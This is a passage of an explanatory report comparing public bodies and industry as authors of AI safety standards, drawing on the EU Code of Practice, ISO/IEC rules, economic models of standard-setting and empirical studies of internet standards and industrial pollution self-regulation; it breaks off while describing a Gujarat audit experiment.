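# Public bodies and industry in setting AI safety standards and research priorities

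## What a safety standard is, who can write one, and how to judge the result

AI safety standards are written specifications for testing, securing and releasing AI systems so that they do less harm. Much of the current work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. This is because the harms governments fear most, such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons, grow with capability.

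Several kinds of organisation write these specifications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are international bodies in which national standards organisations vote. The European Commission has convened experts to draft detailed guidance, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for themselves. People disagree about who should write the specifications. Those who favour industry usually argue that it is faster and knows the technology, while those who favour public bodies usually argue that they do not profit from a weak rule. Both arguments make factual claims, and checking them requires agreement on what "standard", "faster" and "better" mean.

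### Standards, laws, principles and policies

Croatia's national standards institute, HZN, gives the definition common among standards bodies: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Trade law uses a slightly different one. Under the annexes on technical barriers to trade in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a "standard" is voluntary, while a document that producers must comply with is a "technical regulation". The annexes also cover documents not based on consensus. This is useful here because requiring consensus would exclude most of what AI companies write before anyone had assessed it. So a standard is a written, repeatable specification of what a product, process or test must satisfy, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

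A principle doesn't specify a repeatable check. Two inspectors checking whether a model is "trustworthy" can do quite different things and both be right. A company policy, such as OpenAI's ban on using its services to develop weapons, may be precise, but it covers only one company, which can change it at will. A practice can move from one category to another over time. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, notes that social media platforms set up complaint systems voluntarily, competitors copied them, and the EU and India later made such systems compulsory.

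### From a legal duty to a number

In the EU, the requirement to test a model for dangerous cyber capability before release, for example, begins as a general duty in the AI Act of 2024. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A developer cannot tell from this list alone what to test.

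The next layer down is a code of practice, a detailed voluntary text that shows one accepted way to meet a legal duty before formal standards exist. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess, including cyber offence, which it says includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. Signatories must run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) that have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the score must reflect the model rather than a bug in the test, it must hold outside the laboratory, and another team must be able to reproduce it. Testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. Signatories then define measurable tiers of capability, add a safety margin,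 and release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

A protocol has to be more specific than this. Suppose a company puts its model in a simulated corporate network and instructs it to seize control. Somebody has to decide how difficult the network is, which tools and how much computing power the model gets, how many attempts it makes, and what result counts as dangerous. These choices can determine whether the model passes. If it succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In fifty attempts it is about 92%. If a single success makes a model dangerous, the same model would probably pass the shorter test and fail the longer one. A rule based on the success rate avoids this problem, but somebody must still decide whether 5% is tolerable, which depends on how many attackers there are, what they could damage, and how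 much damage society will accept.

The Code lets each company decide what level of danger is acceptable. It does give 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and it requires companies to send the regulator at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. CSET points out that companies must also set their criteria in advance, so they cannot loosen them at the moment of release. But two companies could still run the same test, get the same score and make opposite decisions about release while both complying with the Code.

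Public bodies have no formula for setting the threshold either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the amounts of training computation at which various laws and proposals would begin to regulate a model. The lowest, from a proposed treaty, was 10^21 operations. The highest, in a US executive order and a vetoed Californian bill, was 10^26, which is 100,000 times as many, though all the thresholds were meant to identify risky models.

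CSET describes the European Commission's Code as giving a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators treat anyone who follows it as having met the law's requirements. But the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In EU law, the presumption of conformity properly applies to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

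### Four ways to write one

A government agency can write the standard itself, as NIST did with its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Officials draft the text, take comments and make the final decision without a vote by outsiders, and taxpayers fund the work. The agency's leaders and the politicians above them can stop the text. Companies can lobby or, if the text binds them, go to court. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the researcher Kristina Fort to give this job to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. She predicts that their expertise would make them faster than an ISO/IEC committee, even if people see them as less legitimate.

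A government can also convene experts to write the standard. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came from four working groups, and the final safety chapter lists nine chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The government pays to run the process, while participants or their employers mostly cover the cost of their own time. Outside participants can comment but have no binding vote, and public authorities had the power to approve the EU text. A company cannot block such a text, but it can decline to sign. According to CSET, Meta announced in the month the Code was published that it would not sign. Drafters who want signatures have to consider that possibility, which gives large firms some informal influence.

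Recognised standards bodies work by consensus, which normally means that a text goes forward only when no important party sustains an objection. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve such an objection, but they may proceed if they fail. Countries later vote on the draft through their national bodies. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the only voters are forty participating members, eleven valid votes against are enough to stop the draft, even though 29 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds requirement.

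Companies have no vote in that ballot, but they influence the text earlier, in the working groups where experts appointed by national bodies write it. Although these experts formally act in a personal capacity, their employers usually cover their salaries and travel, so organisations that can spare staff for several years get more say over the wording. Membership fees and sales of the finished documents help fund the central offices.

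Companies can also write standards without following these formal procedures. When one firm writes a standard, its management makes the decisions, pays for the work, and can block or rewrite the text later. The main AI examples are safety frameworks, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. When several firms write a standard together, they agree among themselves who votes and who pays. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) says that private standards may be perfectly valid for their purpose, but that the organizations writing them do not follow the rules of formal standard-setting. One result is that companies can adopt a practice under the same name but with different content. Gupta gives the example of model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models, noting that Meta disclosed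 the training data for its first LLaMA model but had not done so for Llama 2.

On the public route, a public body writes the standard, or orders it and controls its content. Agency texts and convened codes both belong to this route. On the industry route, companies write the standard, alone or through a body they fund and govern. Consensus bodies can belong to either route, depending on who orders and controls the work. ISO and IEC do not fit neatly into either, because countries vote and companies supply much of the labour.

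### Research comes first

No author on either route can standardise a good test until somebody has shown that it measures the hazard. HZN adds a note to its definition that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. When such results are missing, an ISO/IEC committee can register an immature technology as a "preliminary work item" with no target dates. The item lapses after 24 months if it has not become a formal proposal.

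When Scholefield and colleagues reviewed frontier AI testing in early 2025, small changes to the wording of a prompt could shift scores considerably, and nobody knew how to build evaluations that were valid, reliable and comprehensive. The British government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had written in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. The review also reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a low score on a test is stronger evidence about a model's risk than a high one. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is probably no help to someone building a bioweapon, but one that can answer them may or may not be, because building a weapon takes much more than answers. Righetti suggests starting with the evidence that would persuade a policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether novices get further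 with the model than without it, and working backwards from that to design tests.

A research agenda, meaning a ranked or funded list of questions for researchers to answer, therefore shapes standards years before any committee meets. If nobody pays for the study that links a cyber test to real attacks, the eventual standard will contain an unproven test or none at all. Rules about keeping records or encrypting a model's files avoid this problem because they need no new science of measurement. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose work the same review covers, would go further and require developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, so that missing science counts against release. They concede that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, and they turn instead to broader risk assessments, which have the same measurement problem.

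### Measuring speed and quality

The first measure of speed is lead time, the number of months from the decision to develop a standard to its publication in usable form. The WTO code of practice for standards bodies likewise treats a standard as "under preparation" from the decision to develop it. At ISO/IEC, the default periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks (12 for the proposal, 8 for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry draft and 6 for the final vote), excluding time for writing and for answering comments. Committees can shorten or skip some of these steps. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the final voting stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

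Time to revision is the interval between versions of a standard, and for AI it may matter as much as lead time. Scholefield and colleagues cite Miotti and Wasil as proposing that computation thresholds be reviewed at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler as proposing reviews as often as every couple of months. Time to adoption runs from publication until the firms concerned follow the standard in practice.

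The quality of a standard has five parts, and a standard can do well on some and badly on others. Validity is whether the test tracks the hazard. Strictness is how little risk the standard allows, and so how far a firm must depart from what it would have done anyway. A strict threshold on an invalid test burdens firms without protecting anyone. Checkability is whether an outsider can tell if a firm complied. "Five random samples" is easy to check, while "an appropriate safety margin" is much harder. Independence is the distance between those who write or apply the standard and those whom it binds. It has a drawback, because developers know their models best and some claim to get better performance out of them than outsiders can. But developers also have an interest in tests that find nothing. Uptake is the share of the relevant firms that follow the standard.

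Uptake is weak evidence of a standard's quality unless there is also evidence that the standard changed what firms did. Firms readily adopt a standard that describes what they already do, so the least demanding standard may get the most signatures, while a valid and strict one may get few until a law or a large customer requires it. Uptake is also hard to observe. Gupta counted almost 300 AI standards in one public database in 2024 and found it difficult to establish how far companies had adopted them.

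Speed and quality can conflict because validation and outside scrutiny take time. Under ISO/IEC rules, a committee may skip a round of comment to save time, but should not if that would compromise consensus or the quality of the document. For urgent market needs, the committee can publish a lesser document, the Publicly Available Specification, if a simple majority approves it in a single eight-week ballot. Still, a slow process does not guarantee a good result. Months of bargaining over wording do not make a test more valid, and a sound test that arrives two model generations late may no longer measure the hazard.

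### Why interoperability standards are a poor guide

Many familiar successes of industry standard-setting are interoperability standards, which let products work together. An AI-related example is Content Credentials, a common format that Adobe, Microsoft, Intel and other firms developed for recording an image's origin and edits. The format becomes more useful to each firm as more cameras, editing programs and websites support it. Firms may disagree about whose design to adopt, but each wants the industry to settle on one.

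A safety standard usually gives a firm less reason to join. Society gains if the expected harm prevented exceeds the cost of complying, but the firm gains only if its own share of that harm exceeds the cost. Suppose a cyber test costs a firm €2 million and prevents €50 million of expected damage, of which the firm would have borne 1%. Society gains €48 million, but the test saves the firm only €500,000, leaving it €1.5 million worse off and at a disadvantage to any competitor that skips the test. Liability, insurance and reputation can raise the firm's share of the harm, in some industries by a lot, so firms sometimes write strict safety standards unprompted.

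Some standards serve both interoperability and safety. Content Credentials, for example, is a shared format that also offers some protection against deepfakes. But firms' record of quickly producing widely used interoperability standards is weak evidence of whether they would write a strict test for dangerous cyber capability.

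## What economic models predict about speed and quality

Most economic theory of standard-setting deals with compatibility, so its results apply only partly to safety standards. They still help explain why committees can take years to agree, and they help identify when a government should leave a decision to better-informed firms.

### Committees against markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for firms to settle on one design. Firms can negotiate in a committee before anyone commits, or a firm can commit irrevocably to its own design in the market and hope the others follow. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee is slower but more likely to get everyone onto the same standard, and that it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed.

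*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models the conflict between two firms over whose design becomes the standard. Each firm gets C if both adopt the other firm's design, C + D if both adopt its own, and B if they adopt different designs. C is larger than B, so both firms want to agree. D is the extra benefit a firm gets from having its own design chosen, so a larger D gives them more to dispute. It may come from patents, a head start in development, or a stock of older products that the other design would make obsolete.

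To illustrate how the market goes wrong with invented numbers, suppose C is 10, B is 6 and D is 4, and each firm decides every round whether to commit or wait. If waiting barely reduces payoffs, a firm can expect about 10 by waiting for its rival to commit. Committing gives it 14 if the rival waits and 6 if the rival commits in the same round. These options are equally good when the rival commits half the time, so in equilibrium each firm commits half the time. Both commit in a quarter of rounds and exactly one does in half of them, so a third of contests end with incompatible products. In general, this share is D/(D + 2(C − B)), so it falls to a ninth if D is 1.

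Farrell and Saloner point out that committee members avoid this clash by committing to adopt nothing until they agree. A member can also concede at any time and receive at least C. A firm in the market has no such guarantee, because nothing happens while both firms hold back. A slow committee can therefore still be better for its members.

Farrell and Saloner also examined a mixed system, in which firms negotiate but any of them may commit to a standard on its own. They found that this option improves the committee's performance, because a firm that moves alone can end a deadlock. The more firms care about agreeing on a standard relative to getting the one they prefer, the more the mixed system resembles an ordinary committee. An AI company that publishes its own testing rules while an ISO/IEC committee is still negotiating is making a similar move, although its competitors have less reason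 to follow than they would with a file format.

The ranking of committees above markets is open to dispute. In *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards*, Delaney and Driouchi (2024) assume that the payoff from a standard fluctuates unpredictably and that firms cannot recover the whole cost of adopting it. Firms can therefore benefit from waiting, because they may learn whether the standard will succeed. In the model, a firm should negotiate until it expects to gain more by leading than by conceding, and then commit alone. Expected payoffs in equilibrium are the same under committees and markets, so Delaney and Driouchi conclude that neither is better in general. They suggest that there may be no first-mover advantage while a standard is new and demand is uncertain. Those conditions arguably describe AI safety testing now, which would favour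 negotiation.

### Why consensus takes so long

In what economists call a war of attrition, each side holds out until the other gives up. In the textbook version, winning rather than conceding is worth V to each of two sides, and each side loses c for every month of waiting. Both sides know V and c.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each side must be indifferent between conceding now and holding out a little longer. Holding out for a short time dt costs c·dt. If the opponent concedes at a rate of λ per month, it brings an expected gain of λV·dt. Setting the two equal gives λ = c/V. Since either side may concede, the dispute ends at a rate of 2c/V, and the expected delay is V/(2c).

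With V = 12 and c = 1, the expected delay is 6 months. Doubling V to 24 doubles the expected delay to 12 months. The chance that the dispute lasts more than a year is about 14% in the first case and 37% in the second.

The waiting is also wasteful. When V is 12, each side loses 6 on average to delay for a one-in-two chance of winning 12. A coin toss on the first day would give both sides the same chance without that loss. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) credits Farrell and Saloner with this result. Real delays can be far longer than these. The paper cites a mean development time of 87 months from the IEC's annual report for 1991, and mentions Simcoe's finding that internet standards moved more slowly where vested interests were stronger.

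Neither a coin toss nor the textbook model accounts for quality, so Farrell and Simcoe assume that each side privately knows how good its own proposal is. The winner receives W times the quality of the adopted proposal and the loser receives L times, with W larger than L. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L. At v = 1, a given standard is worth twice as much to its sponsor as to the other side.

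A side with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, while its payoff from conceding depends only on the other proposal. So it holds out longer, and the side with the worse proposal concedes first. In this model, delay is useful because it sorts good proposals from bad ones. The loss from delay rises with v, and the delay disappears as v approaches zero. Making everyone more impatient doesn't reduce the loss, because the sides concede sooner but lose more from each month of delay, and the two effects cancel.

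### What a neutral participant can do

Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who understands the situation but doesn't know which proposal is better. This participant can only decide how long to let the argument run before picking a winner at random. For many common distributions of quality, there is a single best time to step in, which comes earlier when vested interest is stronger.

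The table applies their formulas to an example in which quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a standard loses 1% of its value for each month of delay. The first three rows show the expected quality of the adopted standard after that loss.

| | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Consensus with no deadline | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Consensus, then a coin toss at the best moment | 0.57 | 0.55 |
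| Average delay with no deadline | 23 months | 45 months |
| Best moment for the coin toss | month 12 | month 8 |

Open-ended consensus does slightly better than an immediate coin toss at v = 1 but worse at v = 2. Consensus with a deadline does better than both in each column.

Farrell and Simcoe say that the neutral participant could be a large customer, or a disinterested committee member with the deciding vote. It could also be a government agency that must choose by a fixed date but will accept an industry consensus that arrives in time. The agency is the interesting case for AI because it combines public control of the timetable with industry's knowledge of the proposals. An agency with its own testing staff would presumably choose better than at random, which would make an earlier deadline more attractive. Farrell and Simcoe warn that deciding by a literal coin toss could discourage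 firms from adopting the result and attract low-quality proposals.

The model also provides an argument for letting one firm lead. A firm that everyone expects to set the standard has the strongest incentive to improve its proposal, because it is certain to collect the winner's share of any improvement. The incentive is weakest under open-ended consensus, where a firm may lose, or win only after a long wait. But "improvement" here means more value for the firms. A stricter test for dangerous capabilities may benefit the public but leave the firm that designs it worse off.

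The assumptions matter a good deal for safety. Farrell and Simcoe rule out compromise and side payments, and they assume that willingness to wait depends only on quality. They acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a real contest may favour the large firms' proposals. They also assume that both sides prefer either proposal to no standard. A company that would have to delay a profitable release under a strict test may prefer no standard, in which case it loses nothing by waiting and has no reason to concede. The forecast of V/2c is then too optimistic, and a deadline is more useful than the table suggests, provided that missing it does not leave the companies without a standard.

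### When companies choose who certifies them

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, *American Economic Review*, 2006) deals with quality and does not model delay. A sponsor, such as a company with a new technology, first chooses a certifier. The certifier studies the technology, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the sponsor relative to users.

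A tough certifier is less likely to endorse a sponsor's product, but its endorsement persuades more users. According to Farrell and Simcoe, sponsors in this model choose the friendliest certifier that will still convince users. Lerner and Tirole find that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) used data on real organisations and also found that better standards tended to go to bodies friendlier to sponsors. A sponsor's choice of a lenient certifier therefore doesn't by itself prove that the product is bad.

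In a simplified example with invented numbers, a good product is worth 10 to its buyers and a bad one costs them 10. Buyers think there is a 25% chance that the product is good. A certifier endorses every good product and some share f of the bad ones. Buyers will adopt an endorsed product if 0.25 × 10 is at least 0.75 × f × 10, so f can be no more than a third. A certifier that endorsed a larger share of the bad products would persuade nobody, so the sponsor would not want it.

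This discipline depends on buyers suffering the harm. Suppose the bad product is an AI model that helps attackers, so buyers bear only a tenth of the damage. They now lose 1 from a bad product while society loses 10. They will adopt even when f is 1, meaning the certifier approves everything. The sponsor can then pick the most lenient certifier, and each adoption makes society worse off by 5 on average.

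Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation reduces welfare when a standard is attractive. These results apply less well to AI safety, because the certifiers in their model weigh the interests of sponsors and users, and a victim of a cyberattack may be neither. Another of their results applies better. When the range of available certifiers is limited, the sponsor has to concede more than it would like. A government that approves certifiers for AI companies could use this, as long as it excludes the certifiers most accommodating to those companies.

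### Letting the better-informed side decide

A government deciding whether to write a standard itself or leave it to industry faces a delegation problem, in which one party has authority and the other has better information but different aims. The literature goes back to Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed that the party in charge does better to hand over the decision than to ask the informed party for advice, which that party has reason to distort. This holds as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to the uncertainty of the party in charge.

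The calculation below is simpler because the public body acts on its own estimate without consulting industry. All the numbers, and the penalty for delay added later, are illustrative and do not come from Holmström or Dessein.

Suppose the standard limits how much of some dangerous capability a released AI model may have. The loss from setting the wrong limit is the square of its distance from the right one, so large errors count for much more than small ones. The public body's estimate of the right limit is correct on average but has a standard deviation of s, so its expected loss is s². Industry knows the right limit but sets one that is laxer by b, so its loss is b².

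With s = 3 and b = 2, the public body's expected loss is 9 if it decides and 4 if industry does. The public body should therefore delegate, even though it knows industry will choose too lax a limit. If public testing cuts s to 1, the expected loss when the public body decides falls to 1, and it should keep the decision. Public testing can therefore change who should write the standard even if the companies' motives stay the same.

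The party in charge can also delegate within limits, as in Holmström's approach. A public body with s = 3 could let industry choose but forbid anything more than about 3.2 units laxer than the body's own best guess. If the body's errors follow a normal distribution, this lowers the expected loss from 4 to about 3.5. The European Commission's code of practice has no such cap. Dessein found that keeping a veto, by contrast, usually makes the party in charge worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

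The case for delegation is also weaker when the public body does not know how lax industry wants standards to be. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) found in *Communication Breakdown* that a decision-maker who is unsure of an expert's bias may do better to consult the expert but keep the decision. Governments are usually unsure of the biases of AI companies, whose preferences differ and change with competition.

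### The price of a late standard

So far the calculation treats a standard that takes three years as equal to one that takes three months. Adding a loss of 0.2 for each month of lead time accounts for the difference.

| Author | Lead time | Loss from wrong level | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, b = 2 | 10 months | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Public body, s = 3 | 30 months | 9 | 6 | 15 |
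| Public body, s = 1 | 30 months | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Public body, s = 1 | 12 months | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

A well-informed public body loses to industry if it takes 30 months and wins easily if it takes 12. It wins whenever its extra lead time is shorter than (b² − s²) divided by the monthly cost of delay. Here that limit is 3/0.2, or 15 months. Doubling the monthly cost of delay to 0.4 halves the limit to 7.5 months.

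Delay can be worthwhile when somebody uses the time to learn. If a year of testing cuts s from 3 to 1, it prevents a loss of 8, while the delay causes a loss of 2.4. A year of arguing over wording causes the same loss from delay and may prevent nothing. A public body that tests models continuously has an advantage because it has already done much of the learning before anyone decides to write a standard.

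An economic model that assumes the same loss from each month of delay probably understates the problem for AI. One common measure of progress is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI model can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

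At four months per doubling, a twelve-month lead time spans three doublings, so models that could complete one-hour tasks when drafting began could complete eight-hour tasks when the standard came out. After 30 months, the figure would be about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work, and a test built around one-hour tasks would be a poor measure of what the models could do. Industry's ten months cover two and a half doublings, so its standard would also be becoming outdated when it was published. Whoever wrote the standard would have to revise it often.

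Harm may not grow as fast as task length, because longer tasks may not be more dangerous and defenders also get better tools. But even a much slower rise changes the comparison. If the harm from delay starts at 0.1 a month, half the earlier figure, and doubles every year, the industry text totals 5.4, the 12-month public text 2.7 and the 30-month public text 9.1. The 30-month public text is then 3.7 points worse than the industry text, up from 1 point when the monthly harm was constant.

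### Enforcement, secrecy and politics

All of these models end when a standard is adopted or published, so they leave out whether firms comply. That omission is often reasonable for compatibility standards, because a firm that departs from the common format loses customers. But a firm can save money by quietly skipping a safety test. A strict standard published early prevents no harm if firms ignore it, so a standard that takes longer but is enforced through inspections may prevent more harm than the models predict. This strengthens the case for public standard-setting where the public body has legal powers, but adds little to it where the body can only publish advice.

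Secrecy causes problems whether a public body or industry sets the standard. In Lerner and Tirole's model, the certifier can study the offering, but an AI developer can decide how much access an outside tester has and may know about failures it hasn't disclosed. The companies that the public body wants to regulate therefore partly control its s, and they have little reason to reduce it if they prefer to write the standard themselves. Governments keep secrets too, and an intelligence agency may know more than any developer about who would misuse a model, in which case industry's limit is uncertain as well as lax.

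The calculation also assumes that the public body wants the right level. Officials may want to protect a national champion or look tough after a scandal. If such aims push the limit away from the right level by g, the public body's expected loss becomes s² + g². With s = 1 and g = 2, the loss is 5, which is worse than industry's 4 even before counting any delay. The extreme case is capture, where a public body comes to serve the firms it deals with. A fully captured body wants the same lax level as industry, so its loss is s² + b², which is worse than industry's own loss unless the body's information is perfect.

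## Statistical studies and a field experiment from other industries

Researchers have tested some of these predictions in industries with longer records than AI. Studies of internet engineering measure how much commercial interests slow committees. Studies of industrial pollution examine whether firms keep promises that nobody enforces, and whether auditors report truthfully on the firms that pay them.

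### Commercial stakes and the time to agreement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that run the internet. It began in 1986, mostly as a group of academic and government researchers. Companies joined in large numbers as the internet became commercial, and the private sector's share of participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) used this change to estimate how commercial interests affect the speed of standard setting.

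IETF working groups debate drafts at meetings and by email. A draft moves on when the group's chair judges that it has "rough consensus", which implies support from well over half of the active participants. Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. Those that became standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision.

For each working group, Simcoe calculated what share of the organisations on its mailing list had commercial internet addresses. Comparing groups would prove little on its own, because companies may be drawn to the hardest technical problems, which take longer anyway. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental papers as a control. These go through the same groups and review as standards but do not receive the IETF's endorsement. Nobody has to redesign a product because of such a paper, so companies have little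 reason to contest it. If difficult technology or a slow chair caused the delays, the unendorsed papers should have slowed down too.

In Simcoe's main estimate, each extra percentage point of commercial participation widened the gap in completion time between standards and unendorsed papers by 7.8 days. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies almost eight extra months for a typical standard.

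Part of that figure comes from the unendorsed papers getting faster by 3.3 days per point, while standards got slower by about 4.5 days. The eight-month estimate is right only if standards would also have sped up without the commercial conflict. Simcoe's other comparisons give smaller effects.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Standards against unendorsed papers | 7.8 | 234 |
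| The same, using closely matched documents | 6.8 | 204 |
| Matched documents within the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | 126 |

A range of four to eight months therefore seems fair. One possible bias would instead make the estimated slowdown too small. People drafting a fiercely contested standard sometimes settle for publishing it as an unendorsed paper, which makes the control group look slower. To correct for this, Simcoe used words such as "must" and "shall" in each draft's first version to infer which drafts were meant as standards. The estimate rose to 12.3 days per point but became much less precise. The final version of the paper, Simcoe (2012), still links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain.

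The effect was strongest for standards close to the applications people use, where technology was changing fastest and a standard was most likely to disrupt somebody's product. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer, relative to unendorsed papers, than those with only commercial authors. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, since they usually work on one or two standards and cannot offer a company a favour on another. The five-month difference is a weaker result, and it is not statistically significant in comparisons within the same working group.

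The extra months were not necessarily wasted. In Simcoe's model, unlike in the war of attrition, participants can make concessions and the technology improves while they argue, so some delay is worthwhile. Earlier drafts of the paper reported that standards that took longer received more citations, while unendorsed papers that took longer did not. The arguments may have weeded out weak proposals, or important standards may attract both more argument and more citations.

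### A voluntary programme without penalties

A firm that ignores an internet standard risks losing customers, but pollution standards carry no such built-in penalty.

The US chemical industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt the careful ones.

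Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the assessments. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

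*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical firms. The comparison was possible because the US government had required plants to report these emissions since 1987. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they expected from a plant of its size and type in the same year.

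Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Allowing for size and other differences, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2 points.

King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the programme made its members worse. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on a firm's yearly improvement runs from about −0.15 to +0.01, while yearly improvement typically differs from the average by 0.4. A substantial benefit to members is therefore unlikely.

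The programme may have helped in ways this comparison misses. King and Lenox suggest that it could have drawn public attention to non-members and so caused some of their improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and may have made progress on worker safety or transport, which the study did not measure. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

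Dirty firms had reason to join a programme for clean ones because membership offered them some protection. After an accident, a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders had trouble telling which members had really changed. An Australian report on the same programme, *Policing Pollution* (1994), had already warned that it suffered from collective action problems. A later review, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), traces these problems to the fact that the whole industry often suffers when one firm fails to regulate itself.

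By 2002, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle, Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a new management system and required members to follow a security programme with outside verification. The reply describes these requirements but does not establish that emissions fell faster as a result. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. He adds that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

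### Promises to self-police

Responsible Care had no inspectors of its own, but government inspectors may affect whether firms keep voluntary promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when organisations follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's article on the study, reports that surveillance by regulators did more than threats to make firms keep their promises. Short told Ruvinsky that activists could also provide surveillance. But the article also quotes a commentator who points to plenty of evidence that heavy penalties improve compliance.

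Firms with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that self-regulation is less likely to reform the worst offenders. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful where firms already have some motivation to comply, but that it cannot replace enforcement.

Toffel and Short studied pollution itself in a companion paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. Plants that committed to self-police, which involves voluntarily disclosing problems to the regulator, went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for plants with clean records, but they found no evidence of improvement at plants with more troubled records.

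Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of plants that had promised to police themselves, but again the evidence for this came only from plants with clean records. That seems a sensible use of inspectors' time. If regulators relaxed in response to the promise alone, a bad firm could easily reduce its inspections by making one, but Toffel and Short found no evidence that regulators did this.

Firms chose whether to make these commitments, so part of the difference may come from the kind of firm that volunteers. A conscientious manager might sign the commitment and fix a leaking valve, but might have fixed the valve without signing. The result for troubled plants is harder to explain this way, because they also volunteered.

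### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest causal evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's High Court created a system of audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Highly polluting plants must hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year and reports the readings to the state regulator.

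The rules barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

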